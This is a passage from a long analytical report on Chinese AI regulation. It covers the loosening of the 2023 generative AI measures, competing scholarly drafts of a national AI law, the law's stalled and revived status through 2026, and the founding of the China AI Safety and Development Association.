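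By the end of 2022, both beliefs were hard to hold. China's economic growth had fallen to about 3%, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October, and the release of ChatGPT in November had shown how far behind Chinese developers were. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Japanese study of the rules, dates the change of policy earlier, to about spring 2022. By then the stock market was weak and the zero-Covid policy was hurting growth. The government announced that it would end its special campaign against the platforms and return to normal supervision, and antitrust cases against them became rare. If that is right, the leadership began to change course months before ChatGPT was released and about a year before the CAC published its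 draft.

The CAC doesn't seem to have changed course with its draft rules of April 2023, which were strict even towards Chinese developers. In February, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Zhang cites, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Kawashima thinks the draft's detailed clauses on training and data labelling show long preparation rather than a hurried reaction to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March.

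### What changed between April and July

The table compares the main clauses, using the English texts in Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
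| Outputs | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
| Coverage | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China; research and internal use are exempt |
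| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service offered to the public | Only services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension of the service; no fines |
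| Development and *anquan* | Support for home-grown innovation, with no statement of balance | "Equal emphasis on development and security" |

The draft's accuracy clauses would have caused developers the most trouble. A language model generates text from statistical patterns in its training data and sometimes produces fluent but false statements, which engineers call hallucination. No developer can completely prevent this or check every sentence in training data drawn from a large part of the internet. Read strictly, the draft might have banned every existing chatbot. The final text instead requires providers to make reasonable efforts, which Zhang compares to a negligence standard.

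The July text may have changed the rules' coverage less than it seems. In Huang and colleagues' translation, the draft covers research and development as well as services to the public. In their June 2023 analysis, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng called this reading misleading and read the Chinese as covering research and development only where it led to a public service. If they are right, the July text mostly clarified the rule, though the clarification still helped companies that wanted a chatbot for their own staff.

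Removing the fines also changed less than it might seem. The maximum was under US$15,000, a trivial sum for Baidu or Tencent, and the final text still refers to the penalties in the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. It also keeps suspension of a service as a penalty, which is a much bigger threat than the fines were.

Officials also tightened some clauses. Providers must now use foundation models (the large general models that services are built on) from lawful sources, and the CAC can have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng link this new blocking power to the trade in ChatGPT accounts on Chinese shopping sites.

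### Who had asked for the changes

The public could comment until 10 May. Outsiders have mostly had to reconstruct the comments from what people said publicly at the time, so they can match only some of the changes to the draft with a known request.

The closest match between a proposal and the final rules is on the security assessment. The draft required every service offered to the public to submit one. A group of seven Chinese scholars proposed dropping that clause and assessing only services that could actually influence public opinion or mobilise people. The final text does almost exactly this. Sun and Zeng described the proposal in June, before anyone outside the government had seen the final text, so they cannot have written their account to fit the outcome.

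There is also good evidence on the accuracy requirement. About two weeks after the draft came out, Renmin University in Beijing held a conference on it, and Kawashima cites the published summary. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, said that the requirement conflicted with how generative AI works, and that early regulation should focus on illegal uses instead. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT, objected on similar grounds to a blanket demand for truthful data and outputs. The CAC softened the clauses on both data and outputs, but not as much as Wu wanted, since providers still have a duty to improve accuracy.

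Opposition to the rule may not have come only from outsiders. Cheng's employer, CAICT, belongs to MIIT, which later signed the final text. She may have been giving her own view as an engineer, or one that her ministry was also putting to the CAC in private.

The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) wrote in *平衡与发展* that the final text had taken up public comments in exempting research and internal use, but it did not say whose. Han Kun had published suggestions on the draft, as had other lawyers and scholars. After the rules came out, an expert writing on the CAC's official WeChat account endorsed internal use, which at least shows that the CAC was comfortable with the exemption.

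Nobody has identified who wanted the three-month deadline removed. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* says the change was "likely" a result of consulting industry, and that the deadline would have been especially hard on open-source developers. The only evidence that companies influenced the change is that they had a motive. The same is true of the CAC's decisions to drop the fines and a ban on building profiles of users from what they typed.

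Carnegie goes further and says that Baidu "quietly lobbied" for changes. Its footnote cites a Wall Street Journal article about the launch of Baidu's chatbot, dated 16 March 2023, nearly four weeks before the draft was published, so the article cannot document lobbying over the draft. Baidu may well have lobbied, but Wu's public remarks are much better evidence of it than the footnote. Sun and Zeng name five more companies, including SenseTime and Xiaomi, whose input they think played a part. They too rely on public statements, and say only that changes "appear attributable" to that input.

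The new language on development probably came from the economic and science ministries. Besides the phrase about equal emphasis, the final text promises "tolerant and cautious" supervision, calls for sharing computing power and public data, and cites the law on scientific progress as one of its legal bases. The NDRC, whose role in coordinating AI policy was growing, and MOST both signed it and were listed above MIIT and the police ministry. Neither had signed the CAC's two earlier regulations, which other agencies had co-signed.

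Zhang and Kawashima each conclude that officials who favoured development had pushed back against the CAC inside the government. Kawashima also points to a new article in the rules that recognises other agencies' own powers to supervise AI. Their conclusion is a reasonable inference from the text and the signatures, but neither author has a record of what the ministries said.

The phrase about equal emphasis uses *anquan*, which AGORA's text translates as "security". That translation fits the first article, which the CAC had expanded to mention national security. In these rules the word also covers content security. Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang describe the main concern as "information content safety and security".

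### Did the critics loosen the rules?

The dates support the view that the leadership had already decided. On 28 April, 17 days after the draft appeared and 12 days before comments closed, the Politburo discussed the economy. In its published summary, it told officials to value the development of general AI, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Kawashima notes that development and innovation were listed before risk, and thinks the Politburo probably had the draft in mind. The CAC approved the final measures internally on 23 May, 13 days after the consultation ended. This left little time to weigh a large number of comments, although officials could have started reading them in April.

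The government also presented the final rules as part of a wider message to business. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, note that the rules came out on 13 July, a day after Premier Li Qiang met the big internet companies. The NDRC had just endorsed some of the companies' technology projects. In September the CAC also proposed looser rules on sending data abroad. Zhang reads the AI measures mainly as a signal to investors, and on that view their exact wording mattered less than the move to milder rules.

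The April draft is a problem for this explanation. If the leaders had already decided to promote AI, it is odd that an agency so close to them published something so restrictive. The CAC may have been slow to notice the change, thought that it did not apply to political content, or asked for more than it expected to get. In any of these cases, someone still had to show which clauses were unworkable, because that could not be worked out from a sentence in a Politburo statement.

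The critics may also have helped change the Politburo's position. Their complaints about the draft could have reached leaders through ministries or internal reports before 28 April. There is no public evidence of this, but the timing is about as consistent with the critics' influence as with an independent decision by the Politburo.

The leadership's change of priorities probably explains why the rules became milder and why this happened so fast. The same criticism would probably have achieved less in 2021, at the height of the crackdown. The critics do seem to have influenced which clauses changed. Their influence went beyond wording, because limiting the security assessment affected which companies needed official acceptance before they could launch. But the evidence doesn't establish that the critics caused the loosening as a whole.

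It was also fairly safe to criticise this draft. The day before the consultation closed, the state newspaper China Daily (2023) ran a commentary warning of heavy costs for the industry. In the title of her July analysis, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used a phrase common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*. The phrase let a critic argue for looser rules in the CAC's own terms. None of the documented requests challenged the ban on content that threatens the state or the socialist system, and the ban survived.

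### Filing before launch, and enforcement since

A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must still assess the chatbot's security and file its algorithm with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as nearly any general chatbot could. Jia and Wang noticed that the final text no longer explicitly requires this before launch, but officials still treat it as a condition of launching.

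The companies must test their models against a national standard that took effect in November 2025. According to a 2024 Financial Times report cited by Kawashima, officials also test each model before the public can use it, checking whether it refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or Xi's resemblance to Winnie the Pooh.

On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed about a hundred ChatGPT-type apps from its Chinese store. In a notice quoted by Han Kun, it told developers that their apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules. At the end of August, eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the public after completing the CAC's process, according to Asian Legal Business. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and another 238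 in 2024. The increase suggests that the process became more routine, but it doesn't show how many companies the CAC turned away or how long companies waited.

By 2026 companies also had to follow several newer rules. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview from April, ends its list of regulations with one on AI services that imitate people, such as companion chatbots. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in October that enforcement had intensified that year, and attributed this to the requirement to label AI-generated material and to new rules for particular sectors. These rules came after the 2023 measures, so the increase is weak evidence of how often officials punish anyone under the 2023 measures.

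## Scholars' drafts of a national AI law

The CAC's rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots each deal with one kind of technology. In its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council said it was preparing a draft of a broader, national AI law for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese statutes. A statute would rank above the CAC's rules and could create things that the CAC cannot easily create alone, such as new licences and fines tied to a company's revenue.

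The State Council has still not published a draft of a national AI law, but two groups of scholars have written complete drafts, with definitions, penalties and a blank space for the starting date.

Scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into official ones, as Graham Webster explained in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of comments on the first of the two. They can also have little effect. In the early 2000s a government office asked a team that included the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on a privacy law. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the project stalled until officials returned to it in the late 2010s. By then, technology and the law had changed so much that little of the team's text is visible in the 2021 statute.

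### The Model AI Law

A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first version of its Model AI Law in August 2023. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's office for research on internet law, led the work. The group offered the text as a reference for legislators.

The main tool in its 73 articles, which DigiChina published in English, is a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit. A company would need the permit before developing a listed system, not just before launching it. Providers of everything else would file some information with the authorities within ten working days of launch, much as they already did for algorithms. A new National AI Office would draw up the list, issue the permits, investigate violations and impose fines. It would also be in charge of promoting AI, so the CAC, MIIT and the NDRC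 would presumably all have lost some work to it.

The draft doesn't specify what belongs on the list, but it requires the office to consider how important a system is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or illegally used it. These criteria mostly concern *anquan* in the sense of security, since they leave out harm that a system might cause through its own failure. Other articles come closer to safety. One requires that humans can always supervise and control AI, and another that people can take over from a listed system at any time. The translators wrote "safety/security" wherever the drafters seemed to mean both.

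Developers of foundation models would have extra duties whether or not their models were on the list. They would have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, publish a social responsibility report every year and cut off customers who seriously broke the law. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, argued in the DigiChina collection that these duties and the articles on human control showed that Chinese and foreign experts' views on frontier risks were converging. The articles on human control support his argument better than the foundation-model duties, which closely follow what the 2021 privacy law already required of large internet platforms. The drafters may therefore simply have been treating model developers as another kind of platform.

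The group kept revising its text but retained the negative list throughout. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) records an update that September. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) added provisions on open source and intellectual property. The 2025 version, which Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, added whistleblower protection, incentives for open source and a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI.

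### Zhang Linghan's draft

The second group published its 96-article draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), on 16 March 2024. The lead author was Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who had called failure to develop the greatest threat to *anquan*. Five of the six co-authors also taught at universities. The sixth was Cheng Ying, the CAICT engineer who had objected to the accuracy requirement in the generative AI rules.

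Their draft creates no new licence and no new agency. Companies would need a licence only where some other law or regulation demanded one, and existing ministries would supervise AI in their own fields under a national coordination mechanism. The strictest duties apply to "critical AI", which has four categories:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as essential computer networks;
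- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use;
- anything else that laws and regulations specify.

The group left the level in the third category blank, so officials would have had to decide which models counted. A separate article requires developers of general-purpose AI to use "value alignment" (training a model to act on human values), assess the AI's safety regularly and report the results. The draft defines general-purpose AI as having broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in several fields, which arguably describes an ordinary chatbot.

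The draft also gives developers some things they wanted. They could train models on copyrighted work without permission or payment if they named the source and did not unreasonably harm the owner. A company with an effective compliance system could have its penalties reduced or cancelled if it cooperated with investigators.

| | Model AI Law 1.0 (2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Permit to develop or offer anything on the negative list; filing for the rest | No new licence |
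| National authority | New National AI Office | Existing ministries and a coordination mechanism |
| High-risk systems | Whatever the office lists | Four categories of "critical AI" |
| Liability for harm | Developers and providers who neglect their duties must pay, unless they prove they were not at fault | Providers of critical AI must prove they were not at fault; other providers pay if they neglected their duties |
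| Open source | State support but no exemption | Free and open-source AI is outside the law |
| Largest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue |

### One open-weight model under both drafts

Suppose a Chinese company trains a very capable model, lets anyone download the weights for free, and also sells a chatbot that runs on the same model. Months later, a criminal downloads the weights, removes the safeguards and uses the model to break into a hospital's computers.

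Under the first Model AI Law, a company would have to check the negative list before training a model. If that type of model were on the list, the company would apply to the National AI Office with evidence of its specialist staff, emergency plans and safety assessment, and show that a Chinese citizen was in charge. The office would have up to ten working days for a first check and then up to 55 days to decide. Training without a permit could cost the company 4% of its revenue. If a later version of the model changed the risks, the company would have to apply again.

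If the model was not on the list, the company could release it first and file afterwards. The extra duties for foundation models would still apply, and some would be hard to carry out. The company could close the criminal's chatbot account, but it could not take back a copy of the weights. For the same reason, it would struggle to comply with a clause requiring developers to suspend or withdraw a product with an unresolved problem. If the hospital sued and the company had neglected a duty under the law, the company would have to prove that it was not at fault.

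The scholars' draft would not cover the free release, so the company would not have to register the model or assess its risks under this law, even if the model was large enough to be critical AI. A separate article makes providers of foundation models share liability if they know of illegal use and do nothing, but it exempts open-source models. That exemption is mostly unnecessary if the law doesn't cover free open-source AI. The drafters may have wanted it for open-source models that are not free, or they may not have reconciled the two articles.

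As a provider of critical AI, by contrast, the company would have to register the chatbot, appoint someone responsible for security, prepare for emergencies and assess the risks every year. Zhang and colleagues would thus have put the heaviest duties on the only version that the company can monitor and correct, and none on the other.

Zhang Linghan later narrowed her position in a May 2025 essay with He Jiaxin, summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. She still defended exemptions for open-source developers but attached strict conditions. Developers would have to publish more than the weights, document their data and risks, build in safeguards and fix weaknesses that users reported. Those who made money from the model might not qualify, so the company in the example, which sells a chatbot, could well lose the exemption. Concordia AI doubted that developers could meet every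 condition, because monitoring or repairing a model after people have downloaded it may be impossible with current techniques.

### The law disappears from the plan

The State Council's legislative plan for 2025 no longer mentioned a draft AI law and referred instead to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". The legislature's plan had already used similarly loose language the year before, so the change was the State Council's.

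Zhang Linghan played down the change in essays for the People's Daily and Legal Daily. The newsletter AI Safety in China summed up her argument, apparently in its own words, as "evolving, not stalling". She argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints, and that AI requires changes across the legal system that a single statute could not provide. In her view, officials could add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, quickly issue small rules for particular problems, and work up to a comprehensive law later. One of her examples was revising the Road Traffic Safety Law to cover assisted driving.

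This argument is hard to disprove, since almost anything officials did short of abandoning the subject would fit it. Zhang, who had contributed a whole draft to the project, also had an interest in showing that it was continuing. But officials have done several of the things she described. By August 2026 a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law was out for public comment, according to a headline on Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026), a notice of the legislature's autumn agenda.

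The best-known case is the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended on 28 October 2025 for the first time since it took effect in 2017. A new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It also calls for better ethics rules, closer monitoring of risks, and the use of AI in cybersecurity work. AI Safety in China notes that the article is in a chapter on what the state will promote and places no new binding duties on developers. The article contains no permit, register of critical systems or liability rule, so it replaces very little of either of the scholars' drafts.

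The courts have gone further on liability. An opinion from the Supreme People's Court, described by Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, takes a fault-based approach to generative AI that runs as software, so someone who suffers harm can win only if the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe relative to the user. The court is stricter about robots. Judges can therefore now decide cases that both groups of scholars had expected a new statute to cover.

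### The rival drafters write together

In autumn 2025 the journal Science published an article by Zhu and co-authors on China's emerging AI regulation. The co-authors included Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who had led the two competing drafts, as well as Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. Both companies publish open-weight models.

According to AI Safety in China, the scholars argued that China should harmonise and simplify its existing rules, perhaps through a consolidated AI law. They praised the present system for concentrating on companies that offer services to the public and for exempting research and the open release of models. But they acknowledged that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks", and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. They wanted Chinese developers to be more open about their safety measures and to back them with evidence.

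The article gives a different reason for a national law from the one in the first Model AI Law. In 2023 Zhou's group wanted a statute that would add permits and a new regulator. Two years later he co-signed an argument for a law that would tidy up the rules companies already had to follow. He had not necessarily given up on permits, since the third version of his own draft kept them. The article had about ten signatories from different institutions, so it was probably a compromise. Still, the companies' employees signed a document proposing greater obligations for frontier developers, which goes further than a general promise to act responsibly.

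### New drafts and new promises in 2026

Officials began to talk about a law again in 2026. At the legislature's annual meeting in March, the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would speed up its study of legislation on AI and other subjects that year. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, went further and promised to speed up the legislative process for an AI law. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported that he linked this to stronger monitoring of risks and to AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

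Scholars responded with more drafts. In October Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released version 1.0 of their own draft AI law. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reported that it covers questions such as whether developers may train models on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible when a chatbot gets something wrong, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. The Zhejiang text was probably not the only new draft, because Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) listed "expert draft AI Laws", in the plural, among the subjects of its 15 October brief.

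Local governments have also been trying out rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine Outlook, describes local AI legislation as exploratory work toward more forward-looking rules on AI *anquan*, which in this context could mean either "safety" or "security".

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he also promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with *anquan* standards and ethical norms covering a system's whole life. This plan sounds much like the sequence Zhang Linghan had described, except that the government now intends to work on the general and narrower laws at the same time. The phrase "basic, comprehensive" probably means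 a framework law that leaves most details to other rules. Wang did not describe its contents, and neither he nor Jiang is reported to have given a date.

The NDRC, rather than the CAC, made both announcements. This fits the planning agency's growing role as coordinator, but it doesn't show which body is writing the law.

The legislature met that same week, and the new laws listed in Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026) include ones on Antarctica and cross-border corruption, but none on AI. Members also approved the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China had proposed. The Antarctica bill was on its third reading, according to Xinhua's preview of the session. If an AI bill follows the same course, it will probably take several sessions to pass once the State Council submits it.

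### What the drafts achieved

No provision of either draft is known to have become law. The most far-reaching proposals, a permit for listed systems and a National AI Office, do not appear in official plans. Zhang's group proposed a coordination mechanism that resembles the NDRC's present role. But the NDRC was already taking on that role in 2023, before her draft came out, so the drafters were more likely describing the change than causing it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also says that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy.

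The drafts have been more useful for bargaining between companies and scholars over what a law might contain. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of the second Model AI Law came from 20 academic institutions and one company. The third lists a Fu Hongyu as an author, presumably the Alibaba employee who signed the Science article. The Zhejiang draft directly addresses companies' complaints. A company that wants fewer procedures can therefore get its wishes into a proposed statute under a university's name, without lobbying in public. Whether this affects any eventual law is much less clear, because officials have not said which drafts they use.

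Some of the scholars also advise the government. MLex says that the group behind the second version included advisers on AI legislation, and CAICT, where Cheng Ying works, reports to MIIT. They may have brought officials' preferences into the drafts as well as taking their own ideas to officials. If the State Council publishes a law that resembles one of these texts, the resemblance alone won't show who influenced whom. A shared unusual clause, such as Zhang's exclusion of free open-source AI or the conditions she later attached to it, would be better evidence.

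## The scientists and former officials behind the China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, a group of experts who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It presents itself as China's counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up since late 2023 to study the risks of AI. The British and American institutes also test advanced models for dangers, such as whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

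Much of what outsiders know about CnAISDA's origins comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie paper based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents.

### Four people and a university

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He heads the College of AI at Tsinghua University and a research institute there whose undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, has trained staff at some of China's leading AI companies. In 2024 Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. Yao is one of the bluntest Chinese voices on AI risk. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to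 be eliminated".

Xue Lan, the policy scholar who runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, has the best-documented route into domestic policy. He is an outside adviser to the State Council and chaired the science ministry's expert committee when it wrote its ethical norms for AI in 2021. He and Yao helped write a 2024 article in Science that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good.

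Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led work on principles that included keeping AI *anquan* (safe or secure) and controllable. CnAISDA's website did not mention her at launch, but she became the association's main public champion.

Zeng Yi works at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He sits on the national governance committee that Xue chairs, served on a United Nations advisory body on AI, and has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might lead to human extinction. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report he co-led for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC, China's internet regulator, organises. The report listed risks to strategic stability, international security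 "and even human survival".

CnAISDA is centred on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Few other places could have given the group such good access to both Chinese officials and foreign AI scientists. Tsinghua trains much of China's technical elite, and its professors often advise senior officials. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities rarely differ much from the government's. Tsinghua was also founded under American educational influence and has kept close ties abroad. Xue is dean of its Schwarzman Scholars programme, which recruits about 80 percent of its students from outside China.

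### From the 2021 norms to Bletchley

Chinese AI scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s. The concern first appeared prominently in policy in 2021, when Xue's committee issued norms calling for AI to be "always under human control". The norms were not binding, unlike the CAC's rules from the same period.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng signed it, as did other Chinese academics and business leaders. That October, prominent Chinese and Western scientists signed a letter in Oxford calling for coordinated action to stop uncontrolled AI development from endangering humanity. The letter came out of the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings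 that Yao helps convene. Xue signed two of the first three statements from the series.

These statements did not bind any government, but through them Chinese scientists already knew their foreign colleagues when governments took up the subject at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain had invited China despite fierce opposition. Beijing sent a group of academics and a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, who had been an AI scientist. China joined the United States, the European Union and others in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

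Britain and the United States also announced their safety institutes at the summit. According to Singer and colleagues, this gave some of China's leading AI thinkers the idea of founding a counterpart.

### The contest of 2024

The idea became public in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, brought up safety institutes.

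A month later the Third Plenum, which set the Party's economic and social policy for the next five years, made its call for AI *anquan* supervision. The plenum's decision listed this alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks it covered or call for a safety institute. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in the People's Daily, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. His article shows that an official could read the plenum's words as covering frontier risks, but it is weak evidence that the leadership meant them that way.

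A more immediate reason to create an institute came from abroad. The Biden administration was planning the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. According to Sheehan, foreign experts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some Chinese experts who cared about safety then began to press the government to form one. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it through the late summer and autumn.

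Several groups outside the ministries put themselves forward. A safety institute opened in Shanghai in July, and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. This is a direct translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA now uses, so at least the name was in use five months before the launch.

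China missed the San Francisco meeting, although some Chinese experts attended individual sessions. The network started with ten members. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) listed three explanations observers were discussing privately. The bureaucracy might have been slow, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials might have feared founding an institute and then not being invited. Sheehan's later account supports the first explanation most directly, but the other two could also be true.

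### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted publicly on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the country in talks with other such institutes. Yao and Tegmark spoke. The hosts' report, Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), says more than 60 experts took part. It discusses at length the uses of AI in farming, industry and health care, and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries.

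The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris focused more on extreme risks. It proposed a system with the United Nations at its centre and the safety institutes working alongside. It called for the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and for cooperation against terrorists' use of AI. The English version also proposed "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version is a little weaker, because it proposes early warnings about such systems but no thresholds.

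This emphasis on existential risk was becoming less common elsewhere. France and India had announced their own institutes in January, and neither had discussed whether people might struggle to control advanced AI. The Chinese founders probably included the topic because they believed the risk was real, though it also matched the concerns of the original British and American institutes. They could have left it out if the Chinese government had only wanted something that looked like the newest foreign institutes.

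In the South China Morning Post, Fu called for the great powers to keep cooperating on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models against the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing very powerful ones could be catastrophic. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. Her argument suited the Chinese companies that publish such models.

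CnAISDA's Chinese name puts development before safety and uses the word "network". The usual English name reverses the order and uses "association". Singer and colleagues think the choice is strategic, with safety first for foreigners and development first at home. They may be right, but the hosts' English report on the launch used both orders, so some of the variation may just be carelessness.

### What CnAISDA is, and what it lacks

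CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao also has a post;
- the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), two bodies under MIIT.

Zeng's Beijing institute and the Shanghai group are not on the list, though Zeng is one of the experts on the website. CCID is the oddest member, since it mostly provides research and support services to industry and had played little part in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination, or may represent industrial development in a group that is otherwise mostly people who work on safety.

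Because the association is a network, the government did not have to choose among the institutions that wanted the job. Canada, France and India had also spread the work across existing bodies. The network added little new, however. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey published before the launch, had already described most of the eventual members as Chinese organisations doing similar work to the foreign AI safety institutes.

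CnAISDA's place in the government is still not entirely clear. Fu wrote that the founders had government support, and Sheehan's contacts place the association under the NDRC. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation at the NDRC, said publicly that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's position at the NDRC fits what Sheehan heard, but he is not reported to have said that the NDRC supervises the association.

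In autumn 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The article has the same authors as the Carnegie paper, so it does not independently confirm the paper's findings. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself was not set up to do so. The article calls it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", so it was not what the Third Plenum had asked for.

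Most of these features support the view that the state mainly wanted a seat in international meetings. The push for an institute came when China risked being excluded from such a meeting, and the result was an organisation with an English website and no domestic powers. Status seems to have mattered too. Sheehan writes that Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them to Bletchley at the last minute, whereas France sent an early invitation at leader level. Beijing responded by sending a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris.

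The founders and the government could have had different motives. An expert who wanted China to take extreme risks seriously could offer officials access to the meetings, and officials could accept without sharing that concern. Most of the evidence on whether the experts also changed the leaders' minds comes from what the leaders have said since.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

Ten weeks after the Paris launch, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes that the government had not used the first phrase about AI before, and that the second was much more specific than the Third Plenum's wording. Singer and colleagues think the speech suggests that the CnAISDA group may be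 influencing the leadership.

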